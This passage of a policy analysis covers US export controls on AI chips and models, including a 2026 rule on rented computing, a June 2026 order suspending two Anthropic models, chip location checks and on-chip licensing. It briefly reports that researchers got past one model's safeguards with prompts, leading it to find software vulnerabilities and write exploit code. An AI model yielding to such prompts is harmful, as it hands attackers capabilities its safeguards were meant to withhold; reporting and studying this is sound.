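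Beijing also attaches conditions to chip sales. Chinese regulators have reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Antitrust terms that China imposed on Nvidia in 2020 require the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, which makes stockpiling easier. After Washington approved the H20, China raised security concerns about the chip, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that China may use these concerns to press for better chips. Licence conditions give the exporting government less leverage when the buyer's government is willing to refuse the chips.

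### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 contains the most detailed conditions now in force for countries outside China. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules referred to artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the new term follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule still covers the data-centre accelerators and servers that earlier rules called AI chips.

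The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury deals with sanctions and much of America's economic diplomacy, so its role in drafting the rule makes it easier to imagine chip licences coming up in talks about other issues.

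#### The five countries

BIS says it requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Exempting American-owned companies also gives them a commercial advantage over local competitors. There is a security argument for the exemption, since Washington can inspect and punish an American company more easily, but that may not reassure an Indonesian government that wants a domestic AI industry.

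The Commerce Secretary, who can add countries to the list, could judge that many busy trading hubs pose that level of risk. The Carnegie article warned in 2025 that smugglers would move elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, each time Washington restricted another country. If that is right, BIS will need to keep adding countries even if nobody wants to use that power as leverage.

The rule also affects countries that try to design their own chips. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the customer can show otherwise, and designers in countries that face a licence requirement have fewer ways to do so. A start-up in Singapore could therefore find it harder to get its chip made in Taiwan, even if the chip is not an AI accelerator.

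#### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies worldwide, even where ordinary buyers need no licence, and it covers computing power provided to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS will decide applications case by case.

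Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, less than half of what a single company could have bought without a licence each year under the Diffusion Rule. Data centres are counted together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance their workloads as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting its Chinese customers between them.

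A customer might still avoid the limit by dividing its work. Tang and Tran, writing before the rule, reported that if a developer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, regulators might have to set their threshold ten times lower to catch it. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s from each of several unconnected operators could stay below the limit at every one. To detect this, operators would have to compare customer information, which raises privacy problems for their other customers.

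The requirement also covers changes of use. If a data centre in Frankfurt buys chips to serve European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. It also cannot rely on the usual exception for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. The one large exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers these less of a security threat, and the exemption also spares some very large Chinese businesses.

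#### The 90-day demand

Operators that were already renting this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Their contracts may have been lawful when they signed them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* records that BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its earlier view that the export rules did not cover rented computing power. Morrison Foerster describes some of the new rule's statements about the legality of past arrangements as significant but contestable.

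The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, only about four weeks before the deadline for operators. Operators that wait for BIS to soften the rule would be taking a considerable risk.

An operator that plans to expand will probably comply, but one that has all the chips it needs and few American business ties has less reason to.

#### Consequences for governments

BIS has warned "countries that tolerate evasion" that they could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. It said it may also lower a country's status in the US export control system, put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

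Import restrictions are unusual because they would hurt people with no connection to AI. If Washington decided that Thailand was ignoring chip smugglers, it could restrict Thai goods that have nothing to do with computing. It would then be using access to its market to enforce its chip controls, whereas most governments worry that it will use chips to win trade concessions. The 2018 export control law authorises controls on exports, so import restrictions would probably need another legal basis.

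The word "tolerate" gives officials a lot of discretion. A government may fail to stop smuggling because it profits from it, or because it has too few customs inspectors for a large port. BIS has put both the licence requirement and the warning in a published document, but deciding whether a particular country has tolerated evasion would be a political judgement. A government also arguing with Washington about tariffs would have good reason to wonder how the two disputes might affect each other.

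### Trade deals and export packages

The clearest documented bargain of this kind with China involved a corporate ownership rule. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. In October, China announced new limits on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended its limits and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

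This was a trade concession that BIS carried out by changing a regulation. It had little effect on AI chips, because companies headquartered in China already needed a licence for them, whether or not the companies were affiliates of a listed company. But it shows that the administration will suspend an export control as part of a wider settlement. The Congressional Research Service also notes reports that BIS held back other measures against China during the tariff talks.

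The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by only two months, from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. The short extension keeps the rule available for the next round of talks and leaves thousands of companies unsure which of their suppliers will need a licence in the new year.

The administration has tried to sell chips to friendlier countries as part of a larger package. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from hardware and models to applications and standards, to countries that join "America's AI alliance". Joining is a foreign policy condition, but the plan is a policy document and does not by itself change who needs a licence. Germany can buy accelerators without a package, but Malaysia now has more reason to consider one.

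A package can also create more dependence than chips alone. A ministry that buys only accelerators can run any models it chooses on them. Adopting American models, applications and technical standards as well would give it more to replace if relations deteriorated, and Washington could order more of its suppliers to stop serving it.

During 2026 the administration also considered requiring foreign buyers to invest in the United States in return for large numbers of chips. The November 2026 rule did not adopt this requirement. Its main changes concern diversion, rented computing power, chip manufacturing and the removal of the Diffusion Rule. But BIS can ask for investment without a general requirement, as the Emirati agreement showed, and the rule means that companies from five more countries must now seek permission from BIS.

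## What would stop at once if access were revoked, and what would keep running?

How much a cut-off hurts a country depends on how soon anything stops working. A ministry that sends its questions to an American company's model could lose the service the same evening, while one that runs a downloaded model on its own accelerators might notice nothing for months. The table ranks the main forms of access by how quickly a user would notice the loss. The times are approximate, and contracts can change them.

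| Form of access | Who can end it, and how | When the user feels it | What the user still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | The developer blocks accounts | Within hours | Other developers' models, and open-weight models if it has chips to run them |
| Rented computing | The cloud company suspends accounts | Hours to days | Data and models stored elsewhere |
| Subscription software | The vendor refuses to renew | When the current licence runs out | The chips, and software that needs no renewal |
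| Driver and firmware updates | The chip maker withholds new versions | Usually months | The versions already installed |
| Chips on order | BIS revokes the export licence, or imposes a requirement | When the new chips should have started work | Every chip already delivered |
| Installed chips | Nobody can do it remotely, as far as public evidence shows | Over years, as chips fail or fall behind | Working chips |

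### Hosted models and the June 2026 directive

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and users have no copy of it, so the developer can end their access by refusing their requests. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could make a developer do this.

On June 9, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who were to use it to defend computer systems.

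Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy.

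The government's stated reason was security. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He was not demanding anything from a foreign government, so Britain or Japan could not have regained access by changing a policy.

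Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and it later found that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic did that testing itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

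After two weeks of talks, Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, exempting a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Reddie (2026). The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A group of American organisations therefore regained access to that model while the public version stayed off. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on July 1.

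By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about misuse. The order therefore produced concessions, but they came from an American company and concerned its models.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

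Answering a question probably doesn't export anything either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the user of a hosted model sees neither its parameters nor its source code. The government might reply that a foreign laboratory can use distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training its own model on the answers. But under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The two cases are similar, so the distillation argument looks weak.

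An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic also disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, since a company facing criminal penalties will rarely keep serving customers while it waits for a judge to rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

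#### A ban on one country

Cutting off a single country would be easier than what Anthropic had to do in June. AI companies know their customers' billing addresses and roughly where requests come from, and several already refuse to serve certain countries. A ban on one country would also spare American customers, so there would be less pressure at home to lift it.

Users who lost Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude model or to another company's. If Washington ordered every American developer to stop serving a country, its users would have to rely on models from elsewhere, many of them open-weight models from China. How much they would lose depends on the task. In July 2026 British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, according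 to Woodward and Rogoyski. (The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance.)

### Rented computing

A customer that rents accelerators chooses its own model and software, but the cloud company controls the machines and can suspend the account or reduce the number of chips the customer may use. Cloud companies do this routinely, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates it as a method that governments could use today.

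If an American company runs a data centre, the country it is in makes little difference to how fast Washington could cut off access. The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned data centres in Malaysia and the other four newly restricted countries, so it pushes customers there towards the kind of computing that Washington could cut off fastest.

BIS's authority to order such a shutdown is uncertain because it earlier took the view that remote access fell outside the export rules. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS this authority, which suggests that many members think it lacks it now. The November rule avoids the problem by regulating chip exports instead of rentals. Sanctions are a firmer legal basis, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But to use sanctions on a friendly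 country, the President would first have to declare a national emergency, a much more public step than sending a letter to one company.

A customer that loses its cloud account keeps whatever it has copied elsewhere. A health service that stored its only copy of a trained model with the cloud company could lose the model as well as access to the chips. If it has another copy, it can run the model with a provider in another country, though that provider may not have enough chips free.

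### Subscription software, drivers and firmware

Software on a country's own chips would fail more slowly. Nvidia's basic data-centre driver, which lets the operating system use the chip, works offline and needs no renewal once installed. The same is true of the open-source programs that many operators use to run models.

Some paid products need renewal. Nvidia's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines needs time-limited licences from a licence server, and performance drops if it cannot get one. An operator can run this server on its own premises but cannot renew the subscription on its own. Once the subscription ended, the operator would probably have to reorganise its systems so that each machine had whole GPUs. This would be a much bigger nuisance for a cloud business with many small customers than for a ministry running a few large models.

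A vendor could refuse renewals for its own reasons or because BIS required a licence, as it did for chip-design software in 2025.

If driver updates were withheld, existing models would keep running on the installed driver. Problems would start when a new model needed features that only newer software has, or when someone found a security hole in the installed version. The EAR give some protection through a licence exception for updates that only fix errors in lawfully exported software, though BIS can withdraw that exception without notice. The EAR also exempt software that its maker has published widely, which may cover drivers that anyone can download.

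Firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip, is harder to replace. Ansari describes how Nvidia's H100 checks a digital signature on its firmware, using keys that Nvidia builds into the chip. A country without Nvidia's signing key could not supply its own fixes, however good its engineers were. Nvidia could also, in principle, sign firmware that restricted the chip, but the operator would have to install it, and an operator that feared a cut-off could stop accepting updates.

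### Chips on order and chips already delivered

A buyer with chips on order feels a revocation only when the new data centre should have opened, which may be a year later.

If BIS revokes an export licence, nothing in the EAR requires the operator to switch off chips already lawfully delivered under it. Revocation withdraws permission for future exports. Putting the operator on the Entity List would not require it to switch them off either, since a listing restricts what others may send to it.

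The chips remain subject to the EAR. Their owner must keep to any licence conditions it accepted, and may need a licence to send the chips to another country, transfer them to a new user in the same country or put them to a new use. General Prohibition Ten also bars anyone from selling, using or servicing an item if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it.

This last rule mostly matters for smuggled chips, but BIS could also use it against an operator that had bought its chips lawfully. If a data centre in Riyadh broke a condition about which customers it may serve, American companies that knew about the breach would risk penalties for servicing the chips, and continuing to run them could itself be a violation. A government that suspects Washington of looking for a pretext would therefore benefit from keeping good records of compliance.

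A denial order comes closest to an instruction to switch chips off. Its standard terms bar the named party from transactions involving items exported from the United States, and they list "using" among the barred activities. BIS can issue a temporary denial order only to prevent an imminent violation, and it would struggle to enforce the order abroad. It can punish the American firms that supply a data centre, but it has no inspectors who can enter a foreign data centre and shut it down. The operator could keep its chips running for as long as it could manage without American parts and repairs.

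### Whether anyone can switch off a chip remotely

*The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes Nvidia's public position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. The regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and that the technology could be shut down remotely, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied it.

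The allegation that Nvidia's chips can be tracked is more plausible than the allegation that Nvidia can turn them off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. But Foster was also planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which suggests that Nvidia couldn't already turn them off.

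No buyer can prove that a chip with 80 billion transistors has no hidden function. But a remote kill switch has to receive a signal, so an operator that keeps its chips off the internet and refuses new firmware is fairly well protected, unless the designers also hid a timer, which would need no signal.

### Location verification

Several American lawmakers want exported chips to have a way to verify their location. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must have come from within 150 × *t* kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in four milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600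 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds.

The method looks very cheap next to Nvidia's revenue. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years, using a few dozen servers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives a higher figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 servers.

It is less clear whether it would work against a determined smuggler. CSIS reports that critics warn smugglers could fool the checks with proxies or artificial delays. That is a good objection to methods that look up an internet address, but in a timed check a delay can only make a chip seem farther from the server than it is. A more serious weakness is that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could put a small device near the server to answer on the chip's behalf, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About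 AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out.

A missing reply does not prove that anyone has moved a chip, because some data centres have no outside internet connection, for security reasons, and large operators rarely run all their chips at once. A chip's location also shows very little about its use. A chip in Singapore might be running work for an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

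Location checks alone do not stop a chip from working. They would give BIS evidence for refusing the next licence, which affects only new supply. The checks would also give control over installed chips if designers added what Ansari calls "region locking", where a chip stops working unless it can confirm that it is in a permitted place.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require such checks, has become milder since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The original version would have required location verification within 180 days. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including ways of slowing chips down, and the government could have made these measures compulsory within two years.

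The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism and lets it choose the type, such as signals from the chip or periodic inspections of the data centre, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an operator can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

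The industry has not been entirely frank about whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

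As of December 9, 2026, the Act was not yet law, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the defence bill containing it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause would not stop a chip maker from adding one voluntarily, or the government from seeking one under another law, so it does not guarantee foreign buyers that their chips will have no kill switch.

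### How on-chip licensing would work

On-chip licensing would add a renewable permission to the chip itself. In one detailed design that Ansari describes, it would work as follows:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker fixes the licensing authority's public key permanently into the chip. The chip can use this key to check the authority's signature but cannot forge it.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority with a request for permission. The number prevents the operator from reusing an old permission.
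3. The authority signs a permission that includes the number and grants an allowance, which might be a quantity of computation or a period of time.
4. The chip checks the signature. If it is valid, the chip adds the allowance to an internal counter.
5. The counter runs down as the chip works, and the operator has to obtain a new permission before it reaches zero.
6. If no permission comes, the chip stops working or slows down. In a scheme that the research organisation RAND has described, it would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

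The circuit that does the checking has about 40,000 transistors, so a designer could put 10,000 copies on an H100 and use only 0.5% of its transistors. Each copy would control a different piece of essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them to unlock the chip. Another design uses a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, and could destroy the chip's secrets or permanently disable the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure.

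#### From new supply to the installed base

The country in the earlier example has 50,000 accelerators working and 20,000 on order. Revoking an ordinary licence would stop only the delivery of the 20,000. If all its chips needed a new permission every 30 days, the country could also lose the use of the 50,000 within a month.

An on-chip licence stops a chip from working when a new permission fails to arrive, so keeping the chip offline would not protect it, as it could against a kill switch that has to receive a signal. The licensing authority could stop issuing permissions without breaking into anything or sending a command, and could describe this as a delay in processing.

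Shorter permissions would put more pressure on a country. If permissions lasted one year and renewal dates were spread evenly through the year, half its chips would still be running after six months, which would give it time to negotiate or find other suppliers. If they lasted one week, it would have almost no time to do either.

#### How close it is

Parts of the technology for licensing chips already exist. The H100 has permanent keys and can prove to a remote party which firmware it is running, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But those systems depend on the customer being fairly cooperative. A government that had 50,000 chips and wanted to keep using them could take some apart in a laboratory. Ansari finds that licensing strong enough to resist this still needs research and development, and cites one assessment that remote enforcement through hardware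 is "highly speculative".

Ansari cites one estimate that developing the feature would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had it. If chip makers started now, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Adding a guard processor to existing chips might be faster. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years. But someone would have to fit it to chips already abroad, and a government that feared a cut-off would not let them in.

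### Security and trust

The main security objection to on-chip licensing is that it would create a new point of failure. A criminal or hostile state that stole the licensing authority's signing key could issue permissions to anyone. An attack or ordinary technical failure that took the authority offline could stop chips in hospitals and banks around the world. Security features in processors also have a poor record. Ansari lists repeated successful attacks on Intel's protected computing areas.

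Longer permissions would make outages less dangerous, since a one-year permission can survive a week of downtime. But revocation would take longer to work, so designers would have to choose between reliability for the buyer and power for the authority. On tampering, Ansari replies that the chips do not need to be unbreakable. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as with the monitoring of nuclear material. That could work for a treaty that both sides want to keep, but it would not stop an operator that had already decided to defy Washington.

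Keeping buyers' trust may be the harder problem. CSIS compares embedded controls to the Clipper chip, an American plan from the 1990s to put encryption with government-accessible keys in consumer devices. The plan caused an international backlash, and foreign companies advertised their products as the private alternative. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because they worry about America controlling the jets through their software. CSIS expects chip makers in Europe and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips the same way.

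Supporters of location checks reply that the checks would reduce Washington's worries about smuggling and so let it approve more exports. They add that isolated data centres could have on-site audits instead, and that companies would do the verifying, so the government would not be tracking anyone (Center for AI Safety Action Fund). These are reasonable answers about location, but they do not address the buyer's fear about on-chip licensing, which is that Washington will refuse a renewal for political reasons even though the chips are where they should be.

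Under one proposal, a chip's licence would renew unless a majority of a group of countries objected, so no single government could decide alone. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Its value to a buyer would depend on which countries were in the group. Indonesia, for example, would gain little from a group of the United States' closest allies, and the United States would probably not accept one in which China and its partners could outvote it.

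## How long would installed chips last without spare parts or service?

The accelerators now in data centres have no on-chip licensing, so a country that lost its supply could keep using the ones it had until they broke. How long that would take is uncertain, because there seems to be no published study of a large modern fleet running for years without spares. The available records come from operators who could get parts. Most of them counted interruptions to their work, and one chip can cause many interruptions without failing permanently. Their figures suggest that a country would permanently lose less than 10% of its accelerators a year, and perhaps as little as 3%. One reading of an older supercomputer's records gives about 30%, which is probably much too high for current chips.

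### What breaks, and who can replace it

Most accelerators are installed eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors, memory, drives, power supplies and network cards. Cables and switches connect the servers into a cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them caused by hardware, during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. The table groups the main hardware causes and gives likely sources of replacements.

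| Part | Interruptions in 54 days | Where a replacement could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, including their memory | 268 | Nvidia, or another server |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | Several makers, some of them Chinese |
| Network cards | 7 | Several makers |
| Main processors and server memory | 4 | Intel or AMD for processors, several makers for memory |
| Drives | 3 | Many makers |
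| Power supplies | 3 | Many makers, though some models fit only one server |

The accelerator is the part that fails most often and the hardest one to replace. Its high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, so fixing a bad memory stack normally requires replacing the whole module, and only Nvidia can supply a new one.

The chips can deal with some memory faults themselves. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's A100 and H100 keep spare rows of memory and switch to one when a row goes bad. Chips of the A100's generation can do this up to 512 times.

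Other faults may need no new part. A server sometimes loses contact with one of its GPUs, often because repeated heating and cooling has loosened a connection, and reseating the card may fix it. In a cluster of 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records two such dropouts, about 12% of the failures it classifies.

Network parts rarely fail, but a cluster has thousands of them. At the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, an operator with 10,000 such links would lose about 70 a year. It could buy replacements from many suppliers if it used ordinary Ethernet equipment, but would have fewer options if it used Nvidia's own networking system.

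### Liquid-cooled racks

Nvidia's newer systems make more chips depend on each shared part. Its GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators that work together almost as one machine. The rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, too much for fans alone to cool, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on top of the chips. A leak or a failed pump can idle all 72 accelerators, whereas a failed fan in an older data centre would at worst stop eight.

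The replaceable unit is also bigger, because each circuit board carries two accelerators and an ordinary processor. If one accelerator fails, the operator usually needs a new board. Without spares, the operator could keep running the other accelerator or use it to repair another board, but moving a chip between boards is specialist work.

Most of the cooling equipment is easier to get than the chips. Industrial firms in many countries make pumps, hoses, seals and filters, although the connectors and cold plates have to fit Nvidia's design. Technicians also have to maintain the coolant, because dirt can block the narrow channels in the plates and the wrong chemistry can corrode them. A country that relied on the vendor's engineers for this would need to train its own.

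However, liquid cooling could make the chips last longer, since it keeps them cooler and at a steadier temperature. Operators have used these racks in large numbers only since about 2025, so it is too early to know how they age.

### What the export rules allow

If an accelerator needs an export licence, a replacement for it would normally need one too. The main exemption is Licence Exception RPL, which covers repairs and replacement parts. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* includes RPL among the few exceptions exporters can use for advanced AI chips in the restricted country groups, which cover China and the Gulf states. So if BIS revoked a Saudi company's licence for new accelerators, its supplier could still replace broken ones, at least in principle.

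BIS would have to take a further step to stop the repairs. It can suspend the exception without notice, or it could put the operator on the Entity List, which normally rules out licence exceptions. It could also prepare in advance by adding a condition to the original licence that later replacements need their own licence, in which case RPL does not apply.

#### Parts

The US licence exception for replacement parts (RPL) suits routine maintenance but is a poor basis for surviving a cut-off. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets an exporter send one new part for each old one to repair equipment that arrived lawfully, provided nobody has broken the original conditions. The exporter must have shipped the original equipment or confirmed that its shipment was authorised. The old part must then be destroyed or returned to the supplier.

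RPL does not let anyone build up a stock of spares abroad, though the exporter can replace authorised spares from the original shipment as the operator uses them. A country that wants a larger reserve has to buy the extra chips in the ordinary way, with a licence where one is required. If a company's purchases are capped, as G42's and Humain's are, each chip it keeps as a spare reduces the number it can run.

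A replacement also cannot improve the equipment's performance. An exporter could not use RPL to replace a failed H100 with a faster chip, even if Nvidia had stopped making H100s, so repairs would eventually depend on old stock.

The regulation's definition of a part could complicate repairs to liquid-cooled racks. It includes "subassemblies", with the example of a circuit board with components mounted on it, but excludes "major subsystems" made up of several subassemblies. A single GB200 board would seem to qualify, but a whole tray, with two boards, drives, network cards and cooling plates, might not.

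#### Whole machines and repairs abroad

RPL covers defective equipment as well as parts, but on stricter terms. Exporters can use it to replace worn parts, but not equipment that has worn out from normal use. In most countries, replacements for defective equipment must be free apart from transport and labour. For countries in group D:1 other than China, the exporter must also send the replacement within the warranty period or within 12 months of the original shipment, whichever is shorter. Most accelerators that fail during a long cut-off would be past that limit.

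An operator can also send a broken item to the United States or a third country for repair. The item can return to a D:1 country other than China only if the exporter held the original licence and the user and the use have not changed.

RPL permits much less for countries that the State Department designates as supporters of terrorism. Exporters cannot use it to send them repaired goods or replacements for defective equipment, or to replace defective equipment anywhere else if one of their nationals owns it. Sanctions rules further restrict licence exceptions for some countries, including Russia, Belarus and Iran, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

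### Interruptions and dead chips

None of the large training studies directly reports how many accelerators failed permanently per year, but the Llama 3 record allows a rough estimate. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory, a total of 220. Its 16,384 GPUs ran for 54 days, or about 2,420 GPU-years. If each of the 220 interruptions had been a permanent chip failure, the failure rate would have been 0.09 per GPU per year. Including every other GPU-related cause, such as overheating and faulty control processors, would raise it to 0.11.

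Many of those chips were probably still usable. *Leto* (2026) calls a failure "hardware-operable" if training can resume on the same machines without a reset, repair or replacement. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study it cites, which covered 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes resolved 73%. Applying those shares would lower the Llama 3 estimate to between 0.02 and 0.07 a year. The adjustment is rough, because the shares also cover software and network failures, and some of the remaining failures may have needed only a reset.

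#### The Delta system

Error counts are a poor measure of how many chips have died. The clearest evidence comes from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Cui and colleagues studied its logs over 855 days and counted 63,253 errors on its 848 A40 and A100 GPUs. Of these, 38,905 were memory errors that the chip had failed to contain. They came from four GPUs, one of which produced 99% of them. That GPU seems to have kept reporting the same fault for 17 days because nobody had reset it.

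Most of Delta's faults needed a reset, a reboot or a technician's attention. Only six GPUs had serious double-bit memory errors, which probably led staff to replace them, and most of these errors appeared while staff were still testing the system. Six out of 848 GPUs over that period is about 0.3% a year. The true replacement rate was probably higher, because other faults can also ruin a GPU. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time. But the early timing of the failures is encouraging for a country with an established fleet, since its worst chips have probably failed already.

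#### Newer evidence from Meta

Meta later reported a lower rate of interruptions from GPU faults than it had for Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9% of them and faulty GPU computation 7.4%. With eight GPUs in each server, these two causes together produced about 0.03 interruptions per GPU per year, a third of the Llama 3 figure. The paper counts some other GPU faults in a category for devices on the server's internal connections, and including that whole category would raise the rate to 0.05.

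Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause. Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement to fixing particular faults and aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. A country without spares would lose computing capacity with each GPU it removed, and might prefer to keep an unreliable chip for less important work.

The same study reports that Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to just seven servers, and that some investigations took several days. An operator without the vendor's help would need staff who could trace such faults.

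Faults also become less common as engineers learn a new chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta's failure rate on AMD's MI350X more than halved from its peak as the company dealt with new problems. Meta's own test caught more than twice as much silent data corruption as AMD's tool, so a capable customer can do some of this work itself. Still, a cut-off would hurt a country more if it came soon after a new generation was installed.

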